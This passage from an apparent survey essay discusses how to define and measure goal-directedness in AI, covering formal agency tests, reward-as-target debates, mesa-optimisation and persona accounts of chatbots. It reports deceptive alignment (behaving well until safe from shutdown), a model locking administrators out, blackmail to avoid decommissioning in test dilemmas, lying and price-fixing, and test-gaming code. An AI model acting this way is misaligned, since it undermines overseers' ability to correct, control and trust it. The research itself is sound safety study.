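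The intentional stance is a waste of effort for a falling stone. Newton's laws give us the stone's whole path directly, whereas if we said that it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

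At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching through possible continuations, so it merely reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. On Dennett's view, we may say this even if no part of the network represents winning.

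For Dennett, when we say that an AI, as a rational agent, strives for what its goals specify, we are assuming that it is rational in order to predict its behaviour, and we keep that assumption where it helps us predict. It helps us predict AlphaGo's moves on the board, but it gives us no reason to expect AlphaGo to defend its power supply, because assuming that the program cares about electricity doesn't make anything we have observed easier to predict.

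### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues made the comparison between stances mathematical. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a utility function that it optimises, perhaps with mistakes. An observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of explanation, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

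Each probability on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses. To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were more than a hundred trillion rules for choosing a direction from the previous move and the kind of cell straight ahead. Each agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error.

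The device explanation was favoured by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent explanation by about 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The agent explanation was still favoured by almost 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule was unlikely to get there. After 100 random steps, which resemble the twitching robot, neither explanation predicted the movements well, and the observer was 92 per cent confident that the triangle was a device.

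In one run, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An observer who considers only agents with one fixed goal would conclude that the triangle was a device. Orseau and colleagues also allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, and the agent explanation then fit the triangle's movements far better than the device explanation. So a system can count as an agent on this definition even if its goal changes. But if goals can change, an observer who knows that the triangle is heading for the green balloon can no longer predict where it will be heading in fifty steps.

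The paper's subtitle calls this a *relative* definition of agency, and whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could include among the device rules a program that works out what an agent would do and does it. Describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description only by the fixed length of that program, however long the observer watched. The intentional stance has a lasting advantage only for observers who, like us, lack the computing power for such calculations.

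### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake a rock for an agent, because it looks only at what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve designed for the purpose. The paper also points out that if a system makes just one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so short to describe that mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description.

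Kenton and colleagues propose to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

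Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in nine trials out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now sends it the wrong way three times out of four.

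Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned tests like these into an algorithm that uses experimental results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

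The algorithm provably makes no mistakes if five assumptions hold, including that every agent responds to each change by maximising its expected utility. Under weaker conditions it will still find a decision, but it may also report decisions that are not there. The proof therefore gives us a way to recognise expected-utility maximisers and what they are maximising, but it is much less help in working out whether a given AI is one.

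The definition also implies that a trained system may not be an agent on its own. If an engineer replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. After training, a policy is usually frozen and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, though the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

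The implications are less clear for a language-model agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Its weights are frozen too, but it may well change its plan when a user writes that the "delete" and "save" commands have been swapped. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them about such changes in words. By that standard, a language-model agent qualifies wherever it adapts correctly to what it reads, which it may do in some tasks but not others. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its own definition of "functional agency" on the work of Kenton and colleagues, and stresses that the definition concerns how a system functions, not whether it has experiences.

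### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a scale, so they define goal-directedness as how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given utility function.

To use that assumption, we have to know how a system with the goal would behave if it were less than perfect. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a system could reach, and for each level they take the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, the policies they arrive at have the form

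p_β(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. For a sequence of decisions, U(a) also has to take later choices into account. The score of a policy π is then

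MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln p_β(D) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options in each, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. We pick the β that best predicts the system's decisions and measure how much better the predictions from that β are than random guesses.

Take a mouse that starts in the middle of a three-square corridor and can see whether the cheese is to the left or to the right. It moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Our hypothesis is that it values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese, for which β has to be ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability that we gave to the mouse's actual move is

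0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A 50/50 prediction would have scored ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.

Multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant to them, does not change the score. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. They also read the score as an amount of evidence. A longer task provides more evidence and allows higher scores, so it would be a mistake to compare one mouse's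 score in a corridor with another's in a large maze.

If we do not know a system's goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. But if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that leave the actions out, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not tell us much, because that text consists of its actions.

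One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how the best predictor of a policy can differ from the objective behind it. An agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. They calculated the optimal policy for a reward function with one goal square, and then for versions with more. The policy scored 37.8 for the true reward function with one goal square but only 21.4 with two, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But when they used a neural network to search for the most predictive utility function, the functions it found scored 32.1 on average for the same two-square policy. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better.

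The experimenters calculated this policy from the reward function, so we know what it was optimal for. The function that best predicted the policy was narrower than the reward function. If the agent had started closer to another goal square, it would presumably have gone there, and the narrower function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the situations in which they observe a system, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. But they object that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues gives different answers for the same system depending on which variables the modeller labels as adjustable mechanisms.

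They also proved a theorem about instrumental goals. Suppose an agent can affect next week's outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow. Then the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's outcome. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the final outcome. But we cannot tell from a high score for an intermediate outcome, such as having more money, whether the agent wants it for its own sake.

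### Separating goals from ability in language models

A system can fail at a task because it is not really pursuing the goal or because it is not good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure these separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

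GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that a model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high, which the models handled through text commands. In the simplest task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors, to find out how well it *could* measure. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks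 it estimates to be tallest.

Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averages 17 centimetres and the model's real towers average 16.5, the model improves on the random average by 1.5 centimetres and the simulated builder by 2, so the model's score is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers despite random slips and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

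Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

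The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. This ranking also roughly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring its results close to what its measured abilities allowed.

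The method assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If a model is careless there too, Everitt and colleagues will underestimate its abilities and score it too high. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the model to answer briefly and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims very consistently. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. The models they tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

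In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the instructions do not account for everything a model does. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, as we would expect if the goal was guiding it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

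Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. "It is trying to reach the goal square" still predicts its behaviour very well, since 97 per cent of its moves were optimal. Adding "and is somewhat drawn to keys" makes the description slightly longer but better. We cannot tell from the data whether to call the attraction to keys a second goal, a habit or a mistake about the task.

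### Does a goal depend on who is looking?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern extreme cases. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random, so we cannot tell them apart. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again as good as optimal behaviour.

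MacDermott and colleagues have an answer to the maze example. They proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if 0 is also the highest possible score, then all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true, but it only confirms that a maze without cheese is a bad test of whether the mouse likes cheese. An experimenter can test that by adding some. The black hole is a better objection, because the score depends on what we include in the model. The mouse scores 0 if we record only where it ends up, since its choices make no difference to that, but it might get a high score for preferring the left if we also record which square it crossed on the way.

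Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. Adding a statement to the description of one possible goal gives a different goal that may fit everything the mouse has done equally well. The same problem arises with Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a language model that blocks administrators' access to its server. The model might be trying to keep this administrator out, to keep everyone out, or to finish a task without interruption. All three descriptions fit what has already happened, but they lead to different predictions about what the model will do once it has finished the task.

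Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one maze. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its answer depends on what it thinks the first mouse thinks about it. The score that MacDermott and colleagues use treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. Kenton and colleagues do allow for several agents, and game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially. Many AI agents now work alongside people and other AI agents, so this limitation matters in practice.

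All the measures therefore depend on the researchers' choices. Orseau and colleagues had to choose which device rules and which goals to consider, and Kenton and colleagues had to decide whether the thermostat's designers were part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference.

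This does not make the measurements arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Once we have fixed the variables and the rival hypotheses, anyone who does the calculation will get a score of 0.19 for the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the prediction that it will go there next time is right or wrong regardless of anyone's point of view. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings, but they would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. However, nobody can simulate every situation. To generalise from the simulated situations to the rest, we need some description of what the agent tends to do, and a goal is often the shortest one available.

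Several such descriptions predict much of what a chatbot writes, including "it produces likely text", "it wants to help the user" and "it plays whatever character the conversation calls for". On the predictive view, we choose between them by finding conversations where their predictions differ. For instance, if a user asks for code that passes a test but does not work, "it wants to help the user" predicts a warning more strongly than "it produces likely text" does. The view does not require a single goal that covers every kind of conversation. Arghal and colleagues cite Goldstein and Lederman (2025) among the recent work on when it is warranted to attribute goals to language-model agents.

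The hardest case for any behavioural measure is an AI that behaves well only until it is safe from being switched off. Its behaviour so far fits two hypotheses equally well: that it wants to do what its makers ask, and that it wants something else and is waiting. These hypotheses differ even on the predictive view, because they predict different behaviour if nobody could stop the AI. Experimenters can try to stage that situation, but an AI that recognised the test could pass it and go on waiting. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason for combining behavioural tests with measurements of the activity inside a network.

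## The view that training produces dispositions, not a goal function

An AI can wait for a good opportunity to act only if its goal persists in the meantime. In current systems, such a goal would have to come from training, and some researchers doubt that training usually produces one. They think training gives a network many dispositions, each a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and that a goal function describes them poorly.

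### What a training step does

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After each batch of examples, a program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would have affected the score, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the change is

change in θ = α · R · ∇ ln π(a | s)

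Here θ is the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The last factor, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step.

For example, a warehouse robot with a single weight, θ, has to choose between two shelves. It goes left with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50 per cent when θ is 0. If it goes left from that starting point and a scanner registers the parcel in the right place, R is 1 and the last factor is 0.5. With α at 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going left rises to 56 per cent. Without a reward, the weight would have stayed the same.

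The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier that makes whatever the robot has just done more likely. The formula does not store a description of the reward in the robot, and it cannot directly strengthen an action the robot never tries. On average, though, these steps raise the expected reward. The training procedure therefore optimises reward, and the disagreement is about the network it produces.

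### Is reward what the trained agent aims at?

An influential argument from 2022 is that agents trained with reward will generally not aim at reward. An agent aims at reward, in this sense, if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A warehouse robot rewarded for each barcode scan would, if it aimed at reward, hold a barcode in front of the scanner all day. But in training, the computations that came before each reward dealt with parcels, such as reading a label, finding the shelf and lowering the arm, so training strengthened those. It would have strengthened "do whatever makes the scanner respond" only if the robot had already been choosing its actions partly on that basis.

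A cleverer robot might work out how its rewards arise and still leave the scanner alone. If it cares about parcels, it can foresee that rewarding itself for waving a barcode would train it to neglect parcels. This is Omohundro's argument for goal protection, applied to a goal that training produced by accident.

Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but this doesn't show that they pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that bring about whatever always accompanied the reward, such as parcels on shelves and the scanner's beep. Certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and a robot that did this in a real warehouse would soon drive off the loading dock.

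The argument applies best to algorithms like the one above, which strengthen actions without planning. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes the general claim and considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest prediction, so it is natural to say that they aim at reward, or at least at predicted reward.

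Language models complicate the matter further because they have read a great deal about reinforcement learning and about how people grade AI systems before they receive their first reward. A model may therefore reason about what the grader wants from the start, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. When a model passes a software test by writing code that recognises the test, we cannot tell from this alone whether it aims at reward. It may have acquired a habit of satisfying tests, or it may think that passing the test is what the user asked for.

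### Shard theory

If training strengthens whatever worked, it may strengthen different things in different situations. Shard theory uses this idea to explain motivation in terms of shards, which are groups of computations that past rewards have strengthened. Each shard influences decisions in situations similar to those where it was rewarded. A person may want cake when passing a bakery and praise when speaking in public without having a formula for weighing one against the other. According to shard theory, a trained network is similar, and its behaviour depends on which shards the situation activates and how strongly.

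This view contradicts the assumptions that an AI has one goal and that the goal is the same in every context. It also makes goals harder to separate from abilities, because a shard for stacking parcels includes some of the skill of stacking them. Arghal and colleagues observed that GPT-OSS-20B was drawn to useless keys, which looks like a shard, since picking up keys usually helps in games with locked doors.

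Such examples are almost too easy to find, because anyone can explain any behaviour by adding a shard for each oddity, just as anyone can write a utility function that a twitching robot maximises. Shard theory makes predictions only if we can work out from a system's training which shards it is likely to have and what will activate them.

### Optimisers inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, take a middle position. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through actions or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although people optimised its shape to keep water in the bottle, the cap does no searching. A trained network could similarly have a store of good responses without representing an objective.

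But training is itself a search for networks that perform well, and it may find a network that also searches, comparing possible actions by how well they meet some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. A single search procedure can take up less of a network than separate responses to thousands of situations, and it can work in situations that never came up in training. However, searching takes more computation than using a stored response, so training that allows little computation for each decision favours stored responses. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network searches in this way.

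Even if training produces a mesa-optimiser, its objective may differ from the training objective, because training tests only what the network does on the examples it gets. Suppose the warehouse robot is rewarded for putting fragile parcels on the top shelf, and every fragile parcel in training comes in a red box. The objective "put red boxes on the top shelf" then scores as well as the intended one. If the robot has learned the red-box objective and the supplier changes the packaging, it will skilfully lift red boxes of nails to the top shelf and leave the glassware on the floor. Researchers have produced a similar failure in the video game CoinRun.

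Hubinger and colleagues also describe three conditions for a network to behave well as a strategy. Its mesa-objective has to cover what happens after the current round of training, so that the network has something to protect. The network also has to understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect that threat to eventually pass. A network that met all three conditions could do what its trainers want until training ended, and then stop. Someone who believes in shards will mainly doubt the first condition, since a disposition that is active only while the robot handles parcels gives it no reason to plan for next year.

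So Hubinger and colleagues allow that the 2015 sentence may be true of some networks, if "goal function" means the mesa-objective. They do not assume that engineers can discover this objective by reading their own reward function.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Machine-learning textbooks often describe training as if it produced a model that satisfies its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Under this assumption, the trained model has the lowest loss of any possible function over all the situations it will meet in use. Three kinds of error prevent training from producing such a model.

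Imagine a phone app that detects whether a photograph contains an insect, and let L be the percentage of users' future photographs that it gets wrong. Suppose even the best possible classifier would get 1 per cent wrong, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to classify.

- Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent. The phone has room only for a small network, and the best network of that size confuses stick insects with twigs and gets 3 per cent wrong. That adds 2 percentage points.
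- Estimation error comes from training on a limited sample. Most of the insects in the engineers' collection sit on leaves, so the network that scores best on the collection relies partly on foliage. It misses beetles on kitchen floors, finds insects in pictures of salad and gets 9 per cent of users' photographs wrong. That adds 6 points.
- Optimisation error arises because training adjusts the weights in small steps and stops before it finds the network that scores best on the collection. The finished app gets 10 per cent wrong, which adds 1 more point.

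The app's total shortfall is the sum of the three:

10 − 1 = 2 + 6 + 1 = 9

The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be, and that any single error above zero therefore refutes the assumption. The network that scores best on the collection may rely so heavily on leaves that stopping training sooner gives a better app, with 8 per cent wrong instead of 9. The optimisation error is then −1 percentage point, and engineers often stop training early for this reason. Errors can therefore partly cancel, but they would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence, so the conclusion that real models almost never satisfy their objectives perfectly still stands.

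Estimation error matters most for the question of goals because a limited sample changes the objective that the network learns from. A network that is too small or trained too briefly only falls short of its objective. Many more functions fit the engineers' collection than fit the world. Maier and colleagues add that deep learning tends to favour simple solutions, which encourages shortcuts such as looking for leaves. A model can also change the situations it is used in. If users learned that the app worked best outdoors, they would take more photographs there, and the engineers' next collection would contain even more leaves.

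However, falling short of an objective is different from pursuing another one. A chess program that sometimes blunders is still playing to win. The insect app may be only an imperfect classifier, even though "it looks for foliage" predicts its mistakes. Maier and colleagues call any such shortfall "inner misalignment", while Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a network that competently optimises for something else. The three errors make that outcome possible, but we cannot infer from them how often it happens.

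Maier and colleagues also discuss objectives that fail to capture what developers want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect rewards at checkpoints instead of finishing the race. The agent earned high reward, so the case illustrates a gap between what the designers intended and the training objective. It is not evidence that the agent learned to pursue something other than that objective.

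They argue that either gap can become dangerous under strong optimisation. Let G measure how well a model does what its developers want, and M how well it scores. The discrepancy is

ξ = M − G

If extreme values of ξ are more common than extreme values of G, the highest-scoring models will mostly have a large discrepancy, and selecting harder for M can make G fall. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka have proved such results for particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can check which case applies to a general-purpose AI, because nobody can write G down. Maier and colleagues accept this but regard the harmful case as a plausible default, since a model can depart from what people want in so many ways. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their final step, from harmful discrepancies to loss of control, relies on instrumental convergence and so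 assumes that the system will act to protect its ability to reach a misaligned goal. Someone who believes that training produces only context-bound dispositions denies that assumption.

### Models that play characters

The insect app at least has only one training objective to compare the result with. A chatbot is trained on several objectives in succession, and Maier and colleagues point out that these partly conflict. The text it first learns to predict is also written by and about all sorts of people.

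Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot may answer without having picked one. If the user asks for the solution and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, a conversation may leave open which of many characters the model is playing. A chatbot that says it wants to survive may be playing a character with that wish, but it could still do harm if it had access to email and a bank account.

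Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar idea to Anthropic's Claude models and other assistants. They note that a model has to represent people's beliefs and aims in order to predict a story about them. In one of their examples, a model without assistant training continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. On their account, later training selects and refines one of the many characters the model can portray, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves.

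The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training contained nothing about either. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would insert security holes that the user hadn't asked for, and a malicious one is an obvious candidate. When the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't have this effect, because a helpful character would write it too.

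Evidence from inside the networks also supports this view. Researchers can make the Assistant sycophantic or secretive by strengthening some of the patterns of activity that appear when the model reads about sycophantic or secretive people.

We should be careful about taking an AI's word for its goals. When experimenters began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about a secret goal that it must not reveal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its assistant training encouraged this goal. Making paperclips is the standard example of a goal in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably supplied what a fictional AI would be hiding.

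### Whose goal is it?

If this account is right, "the AI's goal function" could refer to something about the network, the character or the user's instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs a simulation, and has no goals of its own, though the Assistant in the simulation may have some.

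An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism might switch between characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar. Or it could usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Both characters are honest, but the system as a whole conceals what it knows. If developers trained for user engagement instead, a switching mechanism could pursue it even if no character wanted to keep people online.

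Marks and colleagues report an experiment that counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a probability problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before assistant training, the same model generally gave the two outcomes about equal chances across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the words it wrote for the user. This could mean that the network itself has acquired the preferences, or merely that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

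Users' instructions supply goals as well. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Its willingness to lie has to be explained by the character or the network, because a different model with the same instructions might have made money honestly. A utility function that described this behaviour would combine the user's aim with limits, or a lack of limits, that came from training.

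### How far training carries over

We can learn something about what training has produced in a model by testing whether the effects extend to unfamiliar situations. A general goal or a stable character should affect the model's behavior there, while a habit tied to one context should not.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, the AI is instructed to serve American interests and learns that Kyle, an executive who is having an affair, is about to decommission it. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that decommissioning would stop them from serving their goal. This is instrumental reasoning of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but the goal came from a few lines of instructions.

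Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. The experimenters first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing, a total of 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, and to about 1 per cent with 85 million tokens of such examples.

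Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the same improvement as the earlier 85 million, although the AI in them never had to act on its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

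Here the goal in the AI's instructions stayed the same, and training changed what the AI was prepared to do for it. The persona account explains this naturally, since someone who gives wise advice about other people's dilemmas is unlikely to blackmail Kyle. But training does not instill a character completely. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. If an AI had a single goal governing everything it did, changing its name should not change its behavior.

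Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on close copies of the test dilemmas improved performance on those dilemmas but not much on the broader tests. They also worked mainly with older models and do not fully understand why their best methods succeed. It seems that training can produce either a narrow habit or a fairly general trait, and that developers cannot yet reliably predict which.

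It may also be getting harder to check why a model acts as it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. With the older models, experimenters could read a justification for blackmail, even if they could not be sure it was the real cause.

### Could the drives merge?

People who expect capable AI to pursue a single goal can accept much of this and reply that it describes an early stage. In a one-minute conversation, the dispositions to please the user and to tell the truth seldom conflict for long. An AI that spends a month building a software product will face that conflict repeatedly, along with conflicts between speed and care. If it resolves them differently from day to day, it will undo its own work and earn less reward. Training on long tasks should therefore strengthen any mechanism that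 resolves them consistently, and a mechanism that did so for every conflict would be close to a utility function.

Reinforcement learning can produce a network that pursues an aim skillfully without drawing on any human character. Marks and colleagues mention networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They expect that much more training after the text-prediction stage would give networks more opportunity to develop goals that do not belong to any character. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger likewise considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

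So far there is little direct evidence of a merger. Developers greatly increased this later training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the persona account had not become worse at predicting how assistants behave. The argument from long tasks also has the same limit as the argument from selection, because a network might learn to balance speed and care perfectly in software projects and remain inconsistent about everything else. Even if its drives did merge, they might form only a disposition to complete whatever task the current instructions set.

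## The view that the ideal agent must be revised for limited minds inside the world

Someone who doubts that today's networks are rational agents can still ask what a perfectly rational agent would do. Several researchers think the usual answer suits only an agent that has unlimited time to think and exists outside the world it acts on. They still take rationality to mean choosing the best means to a goal, but they think we need a different account of the best choice for an agent that is smaller than its world and made of parts that can break.

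### AIXI and what it takes for granted

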